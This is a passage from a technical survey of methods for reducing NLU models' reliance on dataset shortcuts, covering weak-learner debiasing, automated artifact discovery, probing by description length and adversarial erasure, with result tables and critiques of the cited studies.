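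Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, studied the answer's position relative to the nearest passage word that also occurs in the question. They trained BERT only on SQuAD examples in which that word comes before the answer, then tested it on other arrangements. Their two biased models were a fixed rule about where answers lie and a BERT that saw only which passage words also occur in the question. The table gives F1 scores.

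| Training | Shared word just before the answer | Inside the answer | Just after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD, ordinary | 90.3 | 86.5 | 92.5 |
| Shared word always before, ordinary | 88.4 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Product, fixed rule | 85.6 | 46.3 | 25.2 |
| Product, trained position model | 83.2 | 73.8 | 81.4 |
| Learned-mixin, trained position model | 86.3 | 74.3 | 82.7 |

The learned-mixin with the trained position model recovered about half of the loss on answers followed by a shared word, but scored two points lower on the arrangement seen in training. The fixed rule did very badly with the product, probably because of a mistake in the published rule. For this training set, it marks words that come before a shared word, although the training answers come after one. The main model would then learn to avoid the marked words, which are the correct answers in the last column.

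On the full SQuAD training set, the learned-mixin raised F1 from 67.1 to 80.4 on questions that share no words with the passage. There are only 15 such questions, so the gain amounts to about two answers. Shinoda and colleagues call the conclusion unreliable.

### A small study from 2026

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA on SNLI with a hypothesis-only biased model. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of answers matching the biased model's fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The study covers one small model and one dataset, and reports no repeated runs or HANS scores. Its comparison of debiasing strengths is simulated.

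Despite its title, the study doesn't use the product formula. It weights each example by the inverse of the biased model's confidence in its favourite label, whether or not that label is correct:

$$w = \frac{1}{(\max_j b_j)^{\lambda} + \epsilon}, \qquad \lambda = 1.5$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This weighting gives the same low weight to examples that the biased model gets confidently wrong as to those it gets confidently right, even though the wrong ones contradict the shortcut. Reweighting by $1 - b_y$ would keep the confidently wrong examples at nearly full weight.

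The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the biased model exactly as often as the biased model is right, and Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. If 45.8% is correct, the debiased model's 45.0% agreement is close to a perfect model's. If 57.7% is correct, both models agreed with the biased model less often than a perfect one would, so lower agreement would not indicate improvement.

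## Reducing reliance on a shortcut nobody has identified

To train against a biased model that is given only the shortcut feature, a developer must already know the artifact, which is hard when fine-tuning on a new dataset. Since 2020, researchers have tried biased models that don't require this knowledge. They give an ordinary classifier the whole input but limit its data, capacity or depth so that it learns little beyond the easiest patterns. This weak learner should pick up shortcut features by itself, because models tend to learn those first. The training examples it confidently gets right are discounted, and those it confidently gets wrong are treated as contradicting a shortcut. The main model then trains with the same losses as before, such as the product of experts.

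The weak learner in *Learning from others' mistakes* was a BERT with two layers and 4 million weights, compared with 110 million in the main model. Trained on all of MNLI, it reached 67% accuracy on that dataset and answered entailment for nearly every pair in HANS. The researchers read 1,000 training pairs that it had got wrong with high confidence. It had wrongly predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and almost all of these (43% of the 1,000) had a negation in the hypothesis. It had wrongly predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of these (also 43% of the 1,000) the two sentences shared at least five words.

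The negation result is strong evidence that the weak learner found the artifact, because only 32% of the real contradictions in Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI sample have a negation in the hypothesis. The overlap result is harder to judge, since 88.5% of the entailed pairs in that sample share more than two words anyway.

### Limiting the data or the size of the model

Utama and colleagues use a second copy of BERT as the weak learner and train it on a small random sample. They use 2,000 pairs and three passes for MNLI, and 500 pairs and four passes for QQP. The copy then predicts label probabilities for the rest of the training set, and the main model uses these in training. The researchers chose the sample sizes and numbers of passes from the training data alone, so that the copy is only moderately accurate but gives more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9.

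Such a model catches several artifacts at once, so it discounts more examples than a biased model built for one. To limit the damage, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten its probabilities $b_j$ over the $T$ training steps, a procedure they call annealing:

$$b_j^{(t)} = \frac{b_j^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_k b_k^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - (1-a)\frac{t}{T}$$

By the end of training, their setting of $a = 0.8$ changes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. Under reweighting, this raises the example's weight from 0.10 to about 0.17.

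Without annealing, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6% with reweighting, 68.5% with product of experts and 67.7% with confidence regularization. Biased models built to capture word overlap had given similar results. Utama and colleagues also tested the MNLI models on four other inference datasets. Confidence regularization against overlap alone raised accuracy on two and lowered it by about half a point on the other two. With the weak learner, accuracy rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of these gains are small, but this test comes closer to the stated aim than HANS does, because none of the four datasets was built around one heuristic.

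The small BERT gave a similar overall gain on HANS. The table shows what lies behind it, averaged over six runs.

| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 77.0% | 98.1% | 26.7 ± 6.2% |
| Product | 81.4% | 76.5% | 81.1 ± 8.1% | 56.4 ± 5.9% |
| Product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 77.6% | 94.5% | 41.4 ± 8.3% |

The product gained 30 points on the misleading pairs but lost 17 on the others, so overall accuracy rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. Adding the ordinary loss recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNLI but lost half of the gain on misleading pairs. Accuracy on MNLI-hard barely changed in either case, although a hypothesis-only biased model had raised it by three points in earlier work on known artifacts.

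### Training the two models together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train a smaller and a larger model at the same time. Let $l$ and $h$ be their outputs and $\pi$ the share of each label in the training data. The loss for one example is

$$L = -\log \mathrm{softmax}(\log h + \log l + \log \pi)_y \; - \; w \log \mathrm{softmax}(\log l + \log \pi)_y$$

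with $w = 0.2$. The second term rewards the smaller model for being right without help, so simple patterns tend to end up there, and the larger model mostly gains by adding what the smaller one cannot represent.

The larger model could still learn the simple patterns. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues push the two models' outputs to be independent given the label. For each batch, they fit a small classifier on top of each output, so that each predicts the label as well as it can alone, and then multiply the two predictions. If both outputs carry the same clue, the product counts it twice and becomes overconfident. Training then removes the clue from one of them. They report improvements on every test they ran, including HANS and hypothesis-word artifacts, and say that some results nearly match those of an ensemble with a biased model built for the artifact.

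The weak learner can also be part of the main model. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attach a small classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers, reasoning that the lower layers mainly encode words and syntax. The classifier computes an attention weight for each token, and training adds random noise to the tokens in proportion to their weights, which makes the features the classifier uses less reliable for the layers above. The classifier and the main model also reweight each other's examples. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.8, the main model's loss on that example shrinks according to that probability. If the main model gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, the classifier's loss shrinks too.

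The method takes one training run and about half a million extra parameters. It raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 71.2%. Accuracy was 68.6% without the noise and 62.8% without reweighting the main model's training examples, so most of the gain comes from giving some examples less weight.

### One expert for each label

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a weak learner should not choose among three labels. In their experiments on MNLI and FEVER, a classifier trained on all three labels learned examples that follow artifacts more slowly than yes-or-no classifiers did, and learned examples that contradict artifacts faster. Both tendencies make the three-label classifier worse at telling the two kinds of example apart.

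Their method first trains a small BERT in the usual way, then trains a small binary expert for each label, such as one that classifies examples as contradiction or not. If $q$ is the first model's probability for an example's correct label, each expert weights examples of its own label by $q^{\alpha}$ and all others by $(1-q)^{\alpha}$. The contradiction expert therefore concentrates on easy contradictions and on hard examples of the other labels. The main model trains on the product of its own output and the experts' combined output, plus some ordinary loss.

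This reached 72.6% on HANS, compared with 70.0% without the weighting, 68.5% without the split into labels, and 67.9% without either. Training the experts for the full three passes instead of 2,000 steps raised the main model's HANS score from 68.0% to 72.6% but lowered its MNLI score from 83.8% to 82.7%.

### Beside methods that know the artifact

The next figures are BERT's accuracies in percent. Most come from a comparison by Jeon and colleagues, and the rest are from Ghaddar and colleagues. FEVER-Symmetric here means the second version of that test.

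| Biased model | Loss | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Built for the artifact | reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Built for the artifact | product | 82.9 | 67.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Built for the artifact | confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 | 89.1 | 40.0 |
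| Few examples, annealed | reweighting | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Few examples, annealed | confidence regularization | 84.3 | 67.1 | 87.6 | 66.0 | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| Small model | product plus ordinary | 83.3 | 67.9 | 84.8 | 65.7 | 88.0 | 46.4 |
| BERT's third layer | reweighting and noise | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | – | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| One expert per label | product plus ordinary | 82.7 | 72.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 58.1 |

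Ghaddar and colleagues' method raised accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 55.1% to 63.8%. Reweighting against known claim phrases had reached 61.7% on the same data.

The weak learners do about as well as the biased models built for the artifact, and on PAWS they do better. Differences of two or three points between rows mean little because HANS scores vary so much between runs. The two methods with large gains on PAWS, which score above 57%, lose four to six points on ordinary Quora questions.

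### Sound evidence that the weak learner also finds

A weak learner gets some examples right simply because they are easy. Even the copies of BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI pairs correctly classified about half of the pairs that the simple artifact rules get wrong. They had learned something about inference, and training then gave the main model less credit for learning it too.

The drop in performance on ordinary data is clearest on QQP, where F1 for duplicates was 87.9 with standard training, 84.3 with the product and a biased model built for overlap, and 77.4 with the product and the few-examples learner. On PAWS, F1 for duplicates was 48.7 with standard training, 50.3 with the overlap model, and 44.1 with the few-examples learner. F1 for non-duplicates on PAWS rose from 17.6 to 69.4 with the few-examples learner, so much of the improvement there comes from rejecting more pairs.

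Clark and colleagues ran into a more extreme form of the problem. When they trained their smaller model alone, froze it and then trained the larger one with the two models' predicted probabilities multiplied together, results were always poor and sometimes close to guessing. They think the smaller model had learned far more than the artifact. Their smaller models did well alone and had up to half as many weights as the larger one, whereas the two-layer BERT that worked in the same role has under 4% as many. A developer must therefore judge how weak the smaller model needs to be. This choice remains with joint training, because using the same model in both roles was often worse than no debiasing.

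Ghaddar and colleagues found that when they did not reweight their classifier's own examples, it gave a probability of 0.77 to the correct label, contradiction, for a pair in which a man's knees were bothering him and he was "in tip-top condition". The pair has no obvious artifact that reveals the label. With reweighting, the probability fell to zero, and the main model learned the pair. On FEVER, reweighting lowered the classifier's training accuracy from 85.7% to 70.8% and the share of examples it solved with high confidence from 28% to 16%.

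Clark and colleagues also suggest using the shallow knowledge again at test time. In a visual question-answering task, a smaller model will learn that the answer to a "How many" question is a number. The smaller model rules out answers to which it gives almost no probability, and the larger model chooses among the rest. This suits tasks with many possible answers better than natural language inference, which has three labels.

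### Shortcuts that the training data hardly contradict

All these methods assume that artifacts are simpler than the intended rule. Clark and colleagues admit that this isn't guaranteed, but expect complex artifacts to do less harm because models are less likely to fit them. That is plausible for a small model, but a larger one may learn a complicated shortcut that the weak learner misses, and the method then won't discount it.

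An easy shortcut can also be so reliable that few examples contradict it. *Learning from others' mistakes* tests this with 20,000 MNLI pairs in which a prefix names the correct label with a chosen probability. Product training helped when the prefix was right in at least 60% of pairs, but it helped less as that share approached 100%. At 90%, 2,000 pairs contradict the prefix, and at 99% only 200 do. The weak learner still finds the shortcut, but it makes too few mistakes for the main model to learn from.

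The same limit appears in real data. Jeon and colleagues' BERT correctly classified 83.7% of the HANS pairs on which the overlap heuristic fails, but only 45.2% of the pairs for the constituent heuristic and 26.4% for the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted far fewer MNLI pairs that contradict the subsequence heuristic than pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. Reweighting can give the few contradicting pairs more influence, but it cannot add new kinds of sentence.

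Just Train Twice, a related method, trains a model, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out for CivilComments because BERT got only about 3% of the training comments wrong, too few for the second round to work. On MNLI, the method raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 58.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 72.5%.

### Settings that bring the knowledge back

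A method for unknown shortcuts should not need data that tests for the shortcut. Clark and colleagues and Ghaddar and colleagues both tuned their settings on challenge data, which they acknowledge is not ideal. Both then used one configuration for all their tasks, and Ghaddar and colleagues found that several other configurations worked about equally well. Jeon and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for natural language inference, 0.01 for fact verification and 0.3 for paraphrases, and 0.2 was also the best value when they varied $\alpha$ on HANS. They leave open how to choose settings without information about the artifact.

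Utama and colleagues' comparison is the fairest because they used only training data, and their method only matched known-artifact methods on HANS. Even this evidence is indirect. HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS all target artifacts that people had already found, so a good score shows that a weak learner can rediscover those artifacts.

### Finding and naming the shortcut first

Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search itself, so that the developer ends up with a list of named shortcuts. Their pipeline has six steps:

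1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects it if not. The pipeline then merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical filter keeps a pattern if its odds ratio with some label is at least 1.5 and significant, and if this holds again in data set aside for the purpose. The odds ratio is the odds of the label among examples with the pattern, divided by the odds among the rest.
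4. The pipeline looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the trained model does not predict the associated label unusually often there, the pattern drops out.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of examples, as in the test for word overlap described earlier. If the model's probability for the associated label falls by more than three points, and significantly, the pattern counts as verified.
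6. The code for the verified patterns sorts the training data into groups, which a debiasing method then uses.

The first step produced 625 candidates from 5,000 MNLI examples, and the filter kept ten. The table lists five of the ten. One full run cost under ten dollars in model fees.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Fall in probability, in points | Verified for |
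|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | 15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | 11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | 7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
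| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | 7.4 | neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite, is weak evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not matter to the model. The probability fell about as much as it did for negation, and the pattern failed the significance test with only 27 rewritten pairs, compared with 421 for negation. RoBERTa's results are better evidence, since its answers hardly depended on the fourth pattern in 78 pairs.

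As a control, they ran the pipeline on two sets of film reviews. It found words such as "terrible" and "superb", which predict the label strongly, but verified none of them. Their explanation is that such words express the sentiment itself. But a model that reads sentiment should use those words, so it is more likely that BERT did not need any one list of words when the rest of the review pointed to the same label. They ran this control once, on one model.

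The pipeline can show that a model uses a feature, but not that it shouldn't. On CivilComments it verified ten patterns, and the one with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good evidence of toxicity. Six of the other patterns contain identity terms, covering all of the dataset's eight labelled identities except "male" and "female". A person who reads the list can drop the insults and keep the identity terms as shortcuts to reduce, but can't make that selection from a weak learner's probabilities.

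### Repair with the named patterns

For the inference task, the best repair was a product with a biased model that receives only the verified patterns, combined with weights that balance the labels for each pattern. Results are averages of three runs.

| Model and training | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| BERT, best repair | 65.0 ± 4.4% | 71.8 ± 1.9% |
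| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa, best repair | 78.6 ± 0.6% | 72.1 ± 0.3% |

BERT gained 12.6 points on HANS, more than the weak learners did, but it started ten points lower, probably because of the training recipe, and finished below most of them. Accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information gave 60.5% with a plain product, compared with 63.8% for the discovered patterns. The word lists were run once and the patterns three times, and one of the three pattern runs did worse than the word lists on misleading overlap pairs.

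CivilComments has 16 groups, the toxic and the harmless comments about each of eight identities, and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy. The best repair was deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the model's output layer on data balanced across groups. With it, the discovered patterns did as well as people's identity labels had in an earlier study, which used the labels to form the groups and reported 70.1% for BERT. The same repair did almost nothing for natural language inference. With a product of experts instead, accuracy on the worst group of comments was 66.0% using the discovered patterns and 69.3% using the simple word list. For all eight identities, the discovered patterns gave higher accuracy on harmless comments and lower accuracy on toxic comments than the word list.

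The pipeline can only find shortcuts that a line of code can test for. It would miss a news agency's house style or the topic of a comment, though a weak learner might pick up either.

### Preference data

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train it on pairs in which one response was preferred. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery steps to RewardBench 2, a six-part benchmark of such preferences.

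| Part | Pattern in the response | Favours | Odds ratio | Share with that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejection | 6.4 | 82% |
| Safety | an apology, such as "sorry" | preference | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | preference | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | section headings | preference | 2.8 | 47% |
| Ties | much longer than the prompt | rejection | 2.0 | 84% |

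The sixth part, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, produced no significant pattern among 95 candidates. Some of the patterns found in the other parts are probably legitimate. An apology in the safety part is often part of a refusal, and refusing may be the right response. The phrase about solving step by step is a better candidate for an artifact, because it has nothing to do with whether the mathematics is correct. The headings raise the odds that a response is preferred, yet fewer than half of the responses that contain them were preferred.

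Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so their results describe only the benchmark. A test of whether a reward model relies on the patterns would remove the phrase or the headings from a response, leave its content unchanged, and measure whether the reward model's score falls.

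## Checking whether debiasing removed the shortcut feature or hid it

A model trained against a deliberately biased model can do better on HANS because its internal vectors no longer encode whether the two sentences share their words. It may also do better because its output layer gives that information less weight, even though the vectors encode it as clearly as before. HANS scores are based only on the model's answers, so they can't be used to determine which change occurred. The difference matters to a developer who reuses the vectors for another task, because a new output layer could use the shortcut feature again.

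### Scoring a probe by description length

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, looked for the shortcut feature with probes. They took BERT models fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI or FEVER, removed the output layer, and trained a linear classifier on the vector that stands for the whole pair. The classifier had to answer one of three yes-or-no questions:

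- Does the premise contain every word of the hypothesis?
- Is the hypothesis a subsequence of the premise?
- Does the hypothesis (or, in FEVER, the claim) contain one of 27 negation words, such as "not" or "nobody"?

For each question they used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" pairs, so guessing scores 50%.

A probe's accuracy is a crude score, because a probe can memorise its training data and because accuracy doesn't reflect how many examples the probe needed. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured minimum description length, as Lovering and colleagues did, with a method by Voita and Titov (2020). In this method, a hypothetical sender and receiver both have the vectors. The sender transmits the first 2% of the answers using one bit each. Both sides train a probe on those examples, and the sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next 1%. They retrain on the first 3% and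 continue until the sender has transmitted all the answers. An answer to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.1 takes 3.3 bits.

With $n$ examples, $K$ possible answers, and a probe $p_i$ trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the description length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid z_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the vector for example $j$ and $y_j$ the correct answer. Compression is the cost without the vectors divided by the cost with them:

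$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

A compression of 1 means that the vectors don't help encode the labels, and 2 means that they halve the number of bits needed. A feature that a probe can learn from few examples gets a higher compression than one that needs many, even if the final accuracy is the same.

The published values seem too high by a constant factor. A BERT with random weights should score close to 1, but it scores about 1.4 to 1.5 on every question, with probe accuracies of only 56% to 65%. Measuring one length in bits and the other in natural-log units would explain this, because it would inflate every value by a factor of about 1.44. Such a mistake would not affect comparisons between models.

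### Debiased models show the feature more clearly

The table gives part of the MNLI results, averaged over five runs. The HANS columns cover only the pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Training | Biased model | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | – | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
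| Product of experts | overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularization | trained on few examples | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Product of experts | very small BERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | very small BERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

Overlap was much easier to extract from the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and easier still in all eight debiased models. The model that did best on the misleading overlap pairs had a compression of 4.8, compared with 3.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. Compression also rose for both overlap and subsequence as Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the focal loss by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4.

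The increase seems specific to the shortcut features. With probes for nine general properties of language, such as tense and whether the subject is singular, the properties were on average only slightly easier to extract from the debiased models than from the ordinary one. Compression for tense, for example, rose from 2.38 to 2.52.

The results on other data are less uniform. On SNLI, all seven debiased models did better on misleading overlap pairs, but compression for overlap rose in only five, and most of those increases were within the variation between runs. Negation words became easier to extract from the models on SNLI, where compression rose from 3.5 to between 4.4 and 5.2. On MNLI it rose from 2.4 to between 2.6 and 2.9, even in models that did no better on MNLI's hard examples. On FEVER, some of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

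Mendelson and Belinkov claim that the more successfully a method debiases a model's answers, the more clearly the shortcut feature appears in the model's vectors. To support this, they correlated each debiased model's gain on the relevant hard data with its gain in compression.

| Feature | Dataset | Debiased models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negation words | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
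| Negation words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each was computed from only six to eight models. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 with six models, 0.75 with seven and 0.71 with eight. None of the seven does, although overlap on SNLI comes very close. The evidence that debiasing leaves the feature in the vectors is therefore much better than the evidence that better debiasing strengthens it. The HANS scores also leave out the pairs where entailment is correct, so part of each gain may come from the model predicting non-entailment more often.

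### Readable is not the same as used

The output layer may not use everything a probe can read. High compression is a bad sign only for a feature that the model should ignore. Overlap, like negation, is necessary but not sufficient for judging many pairs, so a model that judges them correctly has to represent it.

To test whether debiasing removes a shortcut feature or hides it, Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a linear probe could read two features from RoBERTa after different kinds of training. One feature was overlap. The other was an irrelevant "!!" that they had planted in a quarter of their MNLI examples, and 90% of the examples containing it were neutral.

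| Training | Overlap, compression | Overlap, accuracy | "!!", compression | "!!", accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 90.5% | 47.6 | 100.0% |
| Labels balanced for the feature | 3.6 | 91.5% | 10.2 | 97.7% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 91.3% | 42.9 | 99.9% |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 88.3% | 48.5 | 100.0% |

After debiasing, overlap was about as easy for a probe to extract as before, or easier. Balancing the labels made "!!" much harder to extract, which the probe's accuracy of 97.7% would not have shown. Joshi and colleagues conclude that an irrelevant feature becomes harder to extract after debiasing, but their table clearly supports this only for balancing. Product of experts lowered the compression slightly, and focal loss did not lower it.

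They explain the results for overlap and negation by saying that the model combines these features with others. If a vector represents "not good", a probe can tell that the sentence contains "not". The debiasing losses may add to the effect, because they give the most weight to pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. A model has to recognise these pairs to answer them differently.

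A probe can also read a different feature from the one it is meant to test. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that relies on the identity of individual words. The paper proposes an "encoding probe", which instead reconstructs a model's vectors from a set of features.

A probe for overlap may be detecting the label instead. Suppose that 90% of overlapping pairs are entailments, roughly as McCoy and colleagues counted, and a third of the other pairs are. A probe that answered "overlap" whenever the vector indicated entailment would then be right about 78% of the time without detecting any shared words. Mendelson and Belinkov checked for this by building probing sets from one label at a time, and found the same trends. Such checks matter most when two features nearly always occur together. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) deliberately correlated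 pairs of concepts, such as past tense and passive voice, and found that probes became much worse at recovering the concepts once the correlation reached 0.9.

### Erasing the feature from the vectors

Some methods try to remove the clue itself. In adversarial training, an encoder turns each sentence into a vector and passes it to two classifiers. One sees both sentences and predicts the label, while the other, called the adversary, tries to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The encoder learns to help the first classifier and hinder the adversary. With $n$ adversaries, it minimises

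$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{both sentences}} - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{adversary } i}$$

where each $L$ is a classifier's cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pressure.

A shortcut feature may remain in the encoder's representations even if an adversary fails to use it during training. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, report an earlier finding that new classifiers could recover almost all of the feature once the encoder was frozen. They tested whether training against several adversaries would remove more of it, using InferSent trained on SNLI. After training, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors, and recorded the best accuracy. Guessing would score about 33%.

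| Adversaries during training | Vectors with 256 entries | Vectors with 512 entries | Vectors with 1,024 entries | Vectors with 2,048 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

Training against one adversary removed little of the shortcut from the largest vectors. Even with 20 adversaries, newly trained classifiers still scored 20 points above chance. A larger vector probably has more directions that can encode the shortcut without the current adversary detecting it.

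The result also depends on the kind of classifier used to detect the clue. Stacey and colleagues repeated the test with small non-linear networks as adversaries, as new classifiers, or as both.

| Adversaries | New classifier | 512 entries, 5 adversaries | 2,048 entries, 10 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | linear | 44% | 56% |
| Linear | non-linear | 66% | 66% |
| Non-linear | linear | 55% | 61% |
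| Non-linear | non-linear | 60% | 62% |

After a model was trained against linear adversaries, a non-linear classifier could still detect the shortcut feature with 66% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier reached when the model was trained without an adversary. The training had hidden the feature from linear classifiers without removing it. Stacey and colleagues argue that if a classifier cannot relearn the feature, then a model with that classifier on top cannot use it either. This guarantee is useful but covers only classifiers of the same type, so a low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

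They also report that removing more of the clue improved results on other data. Over 13 test sets, accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points with 20 adversaries, 1.6 with one, and 1.2 with a product of experts. Most of the 2.5-point gain comes from two converted datasets, SPR and FN+, where accuracy rose by 13.5 and 12.2 points. Even so, judging by Poliak and colleagues' figures, the improved model was less accurate on both than always giving the most common label. Without these two datasets, the average gain with 20 adversaries is about 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 for the product of experts. On SNLI's hard examples, the product of experts gained 4.2 points and the 20 adversaries gained 1.7. On the full SNLI test, however, the product of experts lost 3.9 points, while the 20 adversaries gained 0.8.

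Erasure has a different cost when the feature is necessary. Joshi and colleagues used iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear probe with weights $w$, removes the part of every vector $z$ that lies along $w$, and repeats:

$$z' = z - \frac{w^{\top} z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In RoBERTa models trained on balanced data, a probe could no longer detect word overlap well after about 300 rounds of erasure, and accuracy on overlapping pairs that are not entailments had also fallen sharply. RoBERTa's vectors have 1,024 entries, so 300 rounds discard a large part of them, and some of the drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with overlap. Erasing "!!" did little harm, which makes it less likely that this loss of other information explains the whole drop.

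Gonen and Goldberg (2019), whom Mendelson and Belinkov cite, had already found the same problem in word vectors, where debiasing methods cover up gender bias but do not remove it. For instance, a method can remove the difference between "he" and "she" from the vector for "nurse" but leave the vector close to those of other jobs that people associate with women. The coreference system that nearly closed its gap on WinoBias used debiased word vectors, among other changes. Its small gap is evidence about its answers, but the vectors may well still contain gender information.

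### Switching to another shortcut

A model that stops using one shortcut feature may start using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* on six artificial tasks, three with number sequences and three with sentences. They planted two cues in each dataset, both independent of the feature that determined the label. The first was a particular word or number, and the second was a match between the two inputs. They debiased BERT against the first cue only.

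The measure of reliance on a cue is how often the model's prediction agrees with the label the cue favours. A model that ignores the cue scores about 0.5. The last two columns give accuracy on test data without either cue.

| Task | Targeted cue, ordinary | Targeted cue, reweighted | Second cue, ordinary | Second cue, reweighted | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
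| Which first number is larger | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Which five numbers have the larger sum | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Synonym or antonym | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| "And" and "or" | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Whom a pronoun refers to | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 50.2% | 51.1% |

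On the two tasks that BERT could not learn, the model switched almost entirely to the second cue after reweighting, and accuracy without the cues stayed at chance. Reweighting stops the first cue from lowering the loss, but the second still does and is much easier to learn than divisibility. A developer who tested only the targeted cue would therefore think the reweighting had completely succeeded.

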